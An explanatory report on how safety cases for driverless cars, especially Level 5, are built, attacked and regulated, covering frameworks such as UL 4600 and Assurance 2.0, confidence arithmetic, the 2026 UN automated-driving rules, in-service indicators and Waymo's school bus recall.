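Several frameworks set out what a safety case should include. UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. SACE is guidance from the University of York by Hawkins and colleagues. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of arguing about any kind of system. ISO/TS 5083 is an international specification for automated driving. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains Waymo's approach, and Aurora has put an outline of its own approach online.

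| Framework | What the author has to do | How proofs and statistics fit together | Where the car may drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Respond to a long list of prompts and undergo independent assessment | The author chooses the mix and justifies it | The author defines the environment, which can be large |
| SACE | Fill in ready-made GSN patterns | Either kind can support a requirement, at its own level of the design or a more detailed one | Separate claims for inside and outside a defined context |
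| Assurance 2.0 | Record doubts and justify every inference | Each needs a further claim that its model applies to the real system | No limit built in |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Extend existing vehicle standards to cars without a driver to fall back on | It draws on standards for broken parts, misjudged scenes and AI | Levels 3 and 4 only |
| Waymo | Justify twelve release criteria and the evidence for each | Managers weigh measured rates and completed checks together | Level 4, with limits set for each release |
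| Aurora | Support a tree of claims under five principles | Test results, reviews and audits support individual claims | Depends on the product |

UL 4600 sets no pass mark. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* notes that the standard provides criteria for assessing a safety case but no process for constructing one. An author could respond to every prompt and still accept too high a death rate, so the assessor has to judge the reasoning as well as check that nothing is missing. The prompts help a Level 5 developer because they come from outside the company, but they can include only hazards that somebody has already thought of.

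SACE gives more help with structure but covers less. Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leave learned components to AMLAS. They also cover only work done before the car enters service, so a developer following SACE would need other guidance for the monitoring branch.

Assurance 2.0 has the strictest rule about reasoning. In most safety cases, the smaller claims make the larger one likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to guarantee it wherever possible, which often requires an extra "side claim". In the example above, the four branches establish the top claim only if nothing else can cause too many deaths. Writing this down shows that the author left out brake failures and hackers. Even after adding those, a Level 5 developer could not prove the list complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that during development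 the author should mark such a gap with a claim that something is missing, and leave that claim visibly unsupported as a reminder. In a finished case, the author has to acknowledge any remaining gap and justify accepting it.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as an overarching specification that treats AI algorithms as software components needing their own safety documents and validation. The specification only goes up to Level 4, but a Level 5 developer could use its methods.

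Waymo presents its claims in tables of prose rather than diagrams. Each release criterion has two supporting claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. For collision avoidance, the author has to defend both the choice of the NIEON driver model as the standard and the simulations that compare the car with it. Other columns list the limitations of the evidence and the alternatives Waymo rejected, with reasons. This is a sensible way to make authors record weaknesses, but Waymo has published the method and not the completed case, so outsiders cannot check the entries.

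Waymo's approach also relies on limits that a Level 5 developer would lose. Favarò and colleagues explain that managers approving a release can exclude conditions such as denser fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and give each city a different share of it. A Level 5 developer would keep only the gradual release and some control over the number of cars. None of Waymo's twelve criteria requires a mathematical proof.

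Aurora's top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into claims that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. The top claim's wording would suit a Level 5 car because it contains no limits, but Aurora selects the relevant claims for each product milestone. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* points out that the public version of the safety case contains no evidence for the claims. The public version shows how to organise a safety case, but readers can't use it to judge whether Aurora's trucks are safe.

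### Starting the argument before the car exists

Some carmakers treat the safety case as paperwork to complete just before release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) says that this view is widespread in the industry, partly because people can read ISO 26262 that way. Engineers who gather evidence before they write the argument tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have.

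Loba and colleagues want engineers to develop the safety argument alongside the car. The engineers would write a preliminary version once they have the requirements, revise it after the initial design, complete it before the car enters service and keep updating it afterwards. Suppose an early draft includes the claim that the car can estimate its grip on every surface, and nobody can say what evidence would support it. The engineers still have time to add a sensor or plan a winter of tests. If they found the gap a month before launch, they would be under pressure to weaken the claim instead. The paper's worked example covers what a vehicle does when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), which is a much smaller part of the argument at Level 5.

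Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, apply Assurance 2.0 to end-to-end driving systems. They consider such systems difficult to justify by standards alone, because the technology lacks validated standards. They divide the work into writing requirements, testing, and the period after release, and split each stage into steps. At each step, the safety case's author looks for claims and doubts under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment.

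For example, when engineers collect training data, "people" might prompt the question of whether the labellers can recognise a mobility scooter under a rain cover. Chen and colleagues intend the scheme to produce a complete set of safety arguments. The scheme makes it harder to forget a whole topic, but a full grid, like a completed STPA table, does not show that the author has thought of every hazard.

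### How to attack a safety case

A reviewer attacks a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, which might apply to the perception branch as follows:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as video of the car repeatedly failing to detect people in wheelchairs.
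- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the discovery that 2% of the test labels are wrong.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion does not follow even from good evidence. If all the tests took place in Arizona, they may be accurate and still reveal little about Minnesota in January.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a "countercase" arguing that the car is unsafe. This team has the easier job, because one strong defeater can be enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes workshops held to look for defeaters.

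**Missing hazards.** A developer can easily satisfy a claim to have dealt with all *identified* hazards by identifying very few. Aurora's published claim about continuous improvement, for example, covers "all identified potential safety issues" that pose an unreasonable risk. The reviewer should ask for separate evidence that the search for hazards was thorough. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir warn in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (2019) that this search takes longer and costs more as the ODD grows, and give this as one reason why Level 5 is far away.

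Another way to find missing hazards is to ask which claim in the case a real crash would have proved false. In the Cruise crash, the woman ended up underneath the car. The perception claim in the example above covers people ahead of the car, and the decision claim covers only things the car has detected. Both could be true while the car dragged her down the street, so the case also needs a claim about people under the car.

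The reviewer should check that every test report refers to the version of the system named in the top claim, since even a small software change can make old results misleading. When Waymo approves a release, it also uses data from earlier versions that it considers still relevant, and a reviewer should ask how it decides which data are still relevant.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If e is the evidence, c the claim and ¬c its opposite, one measure of the weight of the evidence is

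(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

This weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose version 11 of the perception network passed its test, and the engineers then retrained it to produce version 12. Version 11 might have had a 90% chance of passing if version 12 is good, and an 88% chance if retraining has spoiled version 12. The weight of the old pass is then 0.02 / 1.78, or about 0.01. If the engineers repeat the test on version 12, and a good network has a 95% chance of passing and a bad one a 5% chance, a pass has a weight of 0.9. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "high" or "low" to numbers. Even rough judgements are enough to show that the old pass is almost no evidence about the retrained network.

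**Circular assumptions.** In the example above, the monitoring branch depends on the car recording dangerous events. If the car records only what its sensors and software detect, it will not record a near miss with a pedestrian it failed to detect. The developer might then cite the lack of recorded misses as evidence that perception works, although the record is reliable only if perception works. A reviewer can find such circles by writing down what each assumption depends on and following the chain until it reaches outside evidence or returns to its start. Here, police reports or recordings from a separate roadside camera would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the car's perception.

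**Claims worded to fit the data.** Suppose the network misses three of 30,000 test pedestrians, all three on crutches. The safety case's author can make the record perfect by changing "pedestrians" in the claim to "pedestrians walking unaided". Bloomfield and Rushby give a subtler example, a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures aren't counted, so Bloomfield and Rushby change the claim to N successive tests passed, with no other failures. A reviewer can catch some claims reworded to fit the data by comparing each claim with its wording before the tests. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which helps only if reviewers can see the earlier versions.

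The author should keep a record of every doubt about the safety case, known as a defeater, and how it was resolved. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a more standard way to do this, because current safety cases often give reviewers too little of the reasoning, which people can exploit to game an audit. Summarising the record as a score can hide serious problems. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total, such as 8 out of 10, but does not define how much each one should add to confidence. If the two unresolved defeaters were serious, an author could raise and resolve 90 trivial ones and report 98 out of 100 with both serious problems still open.

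### Five premises at 95%

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the four branches above, and 95% confident that nothing else could cause too many deaths. The argument needs all five premises. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The doubts may not be independent. If the test recordings are unrepresentative, for example, both the perception branch and the branch on unlisted situations could fail. The only figure guaranteed without knowing how the doubts are related comes from adding them:

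1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

With five premises at 95%, overall confidence falls to 75% if no two are ever false together. It stays at 95% if all five doubts have a single cause, because the premises are then all true or all false together. With 20 premises at 95%, overall confidence is 36% if the premises are independent, but could be as low as zero if they are not. To guarantee 95% overall, the reviewer would need 99.75% confidence in each of the 20.

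A result of 77% is the probability that all the argument's premises are true. The car could be safe even if one of them is false, so the result doesn't mean that the car has a 23% chance of being dangerous. Both calculations assume that the premises are enough to establish the conclusion. If the reviewer has a further 5% doubt that they are, the guaranteed figure falls to 70%.

Many safety engineers refuse to multiply such numbers, partly because the result depends on how the author divides the argument into premises. If an author splits a premise held with 95% confidence into five, and the reviewer assigns 95% to each, overall confidence falls to 77% although nobody has learned anything about the car. Merging premises can likewise make doubt seem to disappear. The figures are also usually opinions, and a final percentage can make them look like measurements.

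Proposed methods for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals and found, by altering their inventors' examples, that all of them could give implausible results. In the abstract of *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway write that proponents usually present one example with a plausible answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or study past projects.

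Researchers are still trying to improve the calculation. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives each claim three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so a reviewer can distinguish a claim with evidence against it from one that nobody has tested. In the paper's example, reducing confidence in one assumption reduces confidence in the top claim, as it should, but someone still has to supply the starting numbers.

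The arithmetic is more useful for comparisons. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving claims exaggerated values, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, to see which weak claims most reduce confidence in the whole case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the risk that people will misuse AI models for cyberattacks, also says comparisons should help decision-makers even if the method cannot give an absolute probability of safety. A car developer could use the calculation to decide whether another winter of testing would strengthen the case more than another proof. Reviewers who reject the numbers still need to consider that they may be fairly sure of each of five claims but less sure that all five are true.

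### Do safety cases make anything safer?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. He found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People writing a safety case for a driverless car with a good crash record could easily make the same assumption.

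MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of finding hazards, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and would look for different things if told to find out how it could kill someone. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other published complaints, including that people writing safety cases get little guidance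 on how to construct an effective argument.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That is a fair defence of the method, but Loba and colleagues' account of the car industry suggests that many companies do write them only at the end.

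Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University questioned how serious the bias is. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), he asked why it did not badly affect the engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the US regulator. His example became weaker after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 and investigators criticised how much of the approval work the regulator had left to Boeing.

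Assurance 2.0 and Waymo's column for counter-arguments are meant to reduce the bias. According to Favarò and colleagues, the people who write Waymo's safety case also did not develop the methods it defends, and another independent employee reviews it. This should help, although they all work for a company that wants to release the car.

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues reply that the same is true of most safety activities, which is reasonable if the choice is between a safety case and another untested procedure. But that is no reason to trust a particular case, or to assume that reviewers will find its flaws.

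A developer could measure how well the reviewers do. Before a review, somebody outside the team could plant 20 flaws in a copy of the case, such as a test report from the wrong version or a missing hazard. If the reviewers find 14 of the 20, they are catching about 70%. If they also find 7 genuine flaws, there were probably about 10, so about 3 remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because flaws the team overlooked are usually harder to spot than planted ones.

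## Getting approval and checking the claim after release

In Europe and much of Asia, a government authority has to approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, so the most important reviewer of a safety case is an official. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the regulator mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. Under either system, a safety case contains predictions about future driving, and somebody has to keep checking them once the cars are on the road.

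### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a group of countries, including the United States, that each decide through their own legal process how much of the text to adopt.

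Regulation 185 is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News had reported in June that the new rules would probably apply about a month later.

The table lists the five things a manufacturer has to supply. It draws on the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and on comments that the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) sent to NHTSA. The last column adds what each item would involve at Level 5.

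| Item | What it has to contain | What Level 5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | The company's processes for managing risk, from development until after release, with regular internal and external audits | The processes have to work for every region where customers drive |
| Credible tests | Simulation, track and road tests, with reasons to trust each | The reasons have to hold for ice, fog and unlit country roads |
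| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | The developer cannot drop a claim by excluding a road or a season |
| Data recorder | Safety-related driving data in a standard format, protected against tampering | Investigators may have to collect the data from a car with no phone signal |
| In-service reports | Prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and regular reports on trends | The data come from private owners' cars, not just a company's own fleet |

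Under Regulation 185, officials can ask for demonstrations, audits and further tests, but the regulation sets no numerical pass mark. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment instructions, and some instructions have no matching requirement. Two authorities could therefore check different things in the same safety case, even though the approval system relies on countries accepting each other's approvals.

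The negotiators sent a guidance document to the forum's November session. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers evidence for the requirements and the structure of the safety case, and is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs says the May draft introduced no new obligations, so such guidance cannot fill a real gap in the regulation. Amendments could, but the final drafts are not due until January 2029 under the plan GlobalAutoRegs records.

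It is also unsettled whether a company that makes only the driving system could get it approved separately from the car. Separate approval could let one audit cover many models, but British officials see a risk that it would make legal responsibility unclear. For example, the software supplier can state how hard the car must brake for a safety proof to hold, but only the carmaker can ensure that the car brakes that hard.

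### Could a car without limits get approval?

The UN rules do not appear to exclude Level 5. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls them "use-case agnostic". Neither Sidley's account nor the proposed guidance mentions a ban on systems with an unlimited operational design domain (ODD). One UNECE proposal deals with systems whose ODD has no geographic condition, but it does not discuss systems with no weather limits.

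The manufacturer would still have to describe the ODD. According to Sidley, the description must cover geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. If the manufacturer wrote "unlimited" for each, the authority would have nothing to test. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) is the international standard for describing these conditions, but it is of limited help because it mainly covers Levels 3 and 4 and treats the Level 5 ODD as unlimited.

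A useful declaration would state the conditions in which the car stops because no ordinary driver could reasonably continue, and how it drives when conditions are almost that bad. In fog with 30 metres of visibility, for example, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared must stay below about 49 km/h to stop within the distance it can see. An official can test a specific limit like this, whereas a statement that the car works in fog is too vague to test.

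The declaration would also have to name countries. Under the UNECE proposal, the manufacturer contacts authorities only in countries where it intends to sell or operate the system. To enter another country later, it needs a revised or extended approval. A further UNECE proposal would require an amended safety case wherever traffic laws or driving behaviour differ from those the system has been shown to handle, even if the new area is within the existing ODD. The manufacturer would therefore gain approval one country at a time. This is compatible with Level 5 because SAE International's definition allows legal limits at national borders. Driving customs also vary within countries, so a single country might need more than one safety case.

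Some definitions are still in dispute. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals, proposed counting animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, other experts replied that an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour, and some questioned whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Whether animals count as road users matters more for a Level 5 car, because its developer cannot restrict it to areas without cattle or moose.

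### Who decides in each country

The main national and regional systems differ in who makes the decision and what evidence that body sees first.

| System | Who decides | Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authorities or their technical services | Safety management, hazard analysis, test results and later data from cars in use | In force and amended in 2026 |
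| US, self-certification | The manufacturer, with NHTSA able to investigate and seek a recall | Incident reports and documents requested during investigations | No federal safety standard specifically for automated driving |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, through vehicle authorisation and operator licensing | Probably a safety case like the UN one, then monitoring in use | Detailed rules still to come |
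| China, GB 44721:2026 | The industry ministry, which admits vehicles to the market | Compliance with a mandatory standard | Applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |

The EU system lets officials examine the evidence closely before release. Its regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes criteria for judging whether the manufacturer has covered the relevant traffic scenarios and whether its simulation results are sound. A 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, requires authorities or their technical services to assess the system against these criteria. But the regulation as adopted in 2022 covered only automated parking and vehicles limited to predefined areas or routes, so it did not cover a car designed to drive anywhere.

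American law has no such categories, and no official has to read a safety case before the car goes on sale. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the GTR agreement are expected to start a process for adopting the text, but may decline to adopt it and give their reasons. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write it into law. Federal standards must be specific and objective, and a requirement to argue that no unreasonable risk remains is neither.

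NHTSA is working on narrower changes. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing safety standards apply to unconventional designs, including cars with an automated driving system (ADS). In July 2026 the agency began asking for comments, due by July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and driving under different states' laws. It has also applied to renew its incident-reporting requirements for three years, in a form that it says reduces the burden on companies.

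Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases in the US could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants companies to report any use of remote assistance and the miles driven, because a crash count means little without the distance. Both requests seem reasonable. Waymo already publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not.

Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to use the UN rules for much of the technical approval, alongside its own authorisation and licensing. China's representative told the negotiators, in a session recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that China had based its national rules on the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions. The Chinese standard covers only Levels 3 and 4, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so a Level 5 developer would have no Chinese standard to certify against.

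### Measurements that can prove a claim wrong

A safety case can prove wrong after approval, because the software has changed or because one of its assumptions was never true. Developers can check for this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that show whether a particular claim still holds. Each indicator needs a threshold and a planned response, both set before release so that managers do not choose them later under commercial pressure.

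For the example safety case described earlier, some of the indicators might be as follows (the thresholds are invented):

| Claim or assumption | What to measure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes at least as well as the proof requires | Stops in which it braked more weakly than the proof assumed | After one case, lower speeds on that kind of surface; after a second, stop driving on it |
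| The car misses no more than one in 10,000 pedestrians | Missed pedestrians found with roadside cameras or reported by the public | After five in 16 million miles, stop new sales and investigate |
| Unlisted situations are as rare as the case assumes | New kinds of event per million miles | If the rate doubles, repeat the hazard analysis |
| The car obeys signals that protect children | Times it passes a stopped school bus | After one case, investigate; if it recurs, stop driving near schools at those hours |

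A threshold has to allow for chance. At the rates in the example safety case, the car misses one pedestrian every 10 million miles, or an average of 1.6 in 16 million miles, which is about four weeks of driving at Waymo's pace in mid-2026. It would reach five misses in only about 2% of such periods. If an update multiplied the miss rate by five, the average would rise to 8, and the count would reach five in about 90% of periods.

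A million private cars would drive 16 million miles in about 12 hours, so a large fleet would reveal the fault much sooner, but only if the developer could collect and check the reports that quickly. The fault would put about the same number of people at risk in either fleet before the developer detected it, but many more in the larger fleet while the developer decided what to do.

Lagging indicators, such as deaths and injuries, measure harm already done. Leading indicators measure warning signs, such as near misses. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of two leading indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, for a crash and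 a stretch of normal driving picked at random, the indicator will show more danger for the crash about 88% of the time.

These results are useful for the crashes that human drivers have, many of which involve following too closely, but an ADS may fail in other ways. For example, a car that passes a stopped school bus on an empty road can have plenty of space around it, so neither indicator would register a problem.

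### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. Compliance with traffic rules is one of Waymo's twelve release criteria, so with each software release Waymo implicitly claimed that its cars would do this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of how they failed to do so.

| Date | Event |
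|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the bus has retracted its stop arm |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
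| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a formal recall |

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. This feature existed before the August release and had not previously caused the problem. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The fix stopped this feature from overriding the requirement to remain stopped.

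An engineer who retested only the prediction software after the August change could easily have missed the fault, because the new predictions caused harm only through a feature that nobody had changed. The developer must therefore recheck the old requirements on the whole car after an update. This complicates a Dutch proposal to regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's management processes, partly to avoid reapproving every model update. Good processes should include such a check, but Waymo had a detailed release process and still released the software with the fault.

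Police issued 12 citations for Waymo cars illegally passing school buses between 25 September and 14 November. No collisions resulted, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer could still point to 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. Waymo's own monitoring found the first case, which had not led to a citation. But 38 days passed before the company ordered the fix, and another 18 before every car had it.

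School officials in Austin counted at least three more violations after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). By late January the district had documented 23 in all, as Education Week (2026) reported, and federal accident investigators had opened an inquiry.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty oncoming Waymo stopped correctly for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

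The investigators had not determined the cause when they published this account in March. The November fix was for cars that wrongly decided to clear the road, but here the car moved after a person gave it wrong information. A developer who counted every stopped bus that a car passed would have caught both problems, which watching only for the original software fault would not have done. The claim about school buses therefore has to cover the remote staff, their training and the video they see. British negotiators have suggested developing UN requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive, a situation that a Level 5 car would need to be able to handle from the start.

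The recall report does not give the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, so the effect of the fix is hard to judge. As with the pedestrian tests, supporting a claim that the cars wrongly pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped buses would take about 30,000 recorded encounters without a violation. The district's count is valuable because it came from cameras on the buses, which can record a violation even if the car never recognised the bus.

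Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a particular change within about a month. Tracing a fault might be harder in an end-to-end system. Japan raised this concern in October and proposed that the UN negotiators consider specific requirements for such systems.

School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours. A company that runs a Level 4 service can agree to such a request and lose a few hours' business, as Waymo did when it restricted service because of flooded roads in May 2026. To comply, the maker of a Level 5 car sold to families would have to stop the car from driving parents to the school gate during those hours. That restriction would make it a Level 4 car, and if it had no steering wheel, its owners could not drive it themselves.

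### Can gradual release replace proof?

Some people conclude that developers should try to prove less in advance and instead release a few cars, watch them closely and add more as the record improves. This limits the harm from a mistake. If 100 cars drive 1,000 miles each in their first month and are ten times as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that they kill somebody is about 1%. A million such cars would kill about 110 people in the same month.

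But a small release also provides little evidence of safety. A hundred thousand miles without a death shows, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 2,700 times the human rate. This trade-off between limiting harm and gathering evidence applies to fleets of any size. To have a 95% chance of identifying a dangerous car through at least one death, the developer has to plan enough driving that such a car would kill three people on average if nobody stopped it. Leading indicators can give an earlier warning, but someone has to show in advance that they detect the kinds of failures that cause deaths.

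The small early stage of a release can also fail to reveal a fault, as happened with Waymo's school bus violations. Its August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and the first known violation came about a week later. A stage also has to include the conditions that matter, and a month of driving in July would include very few school buses and no snow.

Before gradual release starts, the developer therefore has to justify the first stage with tests, analysis and perhaps a cautious Bayesian calculation, and must be able to halt the cars quickly. People on the street share the risk without having bought the car or agreed to a trial. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 52% of American adults wanted local government to keep the power to decide whether and how self-driving cars operate in their communities, and 21% did not.

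A manufacturer that sells a Level 5 car everywhere at once cannot start with a limited set of driving conditions. Selling only 100 cars across the country at first would limit the number of people harmed, but those cars would be spread across thousands of different conditions and would encounter each rare one too seldom to provide much evidence. If one of them failed on an icy mountain road, the manufacturer could not bar the cars from such roads and keep them running elsewhere without giving up the claim that they are Level 5.

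A developer would do better to start at Level 4 and add one kind of driving at a time, such as motorways in the rain, then at night, then in light snow. Each addition can have its own indicators and its own acceptance criterion, based on how people drive in those conditions. The developer can quickly collect many miles in the new conditions and withdraw from them if the results are bad. It also builds a record of how often its predictions before each expansion were right, which would help an assessor decide how much prior confidence to allow for the next one.

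This approach has drawbacks. If ten of the additions are kinds of winter driving and the developer adds one each winter, the last will take ten years. People in snowy and remote places would wait longest, while human drivers continued to kill people there. Developers also have to test conditions in combination, because a car that copes with snow and with roadworks may not cope with roadworks hidden by snow.

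The advantage is that the final move to Level 5 could be small. Suppose the Level 4 conditions have grown to cover 99.9% of ordinary driving, and a million cars drive 12 billion miles a year. Removing the last limits would add only 12 million miles a year. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers in the added conditions, they would cause about 1.3 deaths a year, compared with 1,320 if they were that dangerous everywhere. The extra risk would fall mainly on the few communities where the added conditions are common. But the safety record in those conditions would grow slowly, because the million cars would need about 23 years to drive 275 million miles in them.
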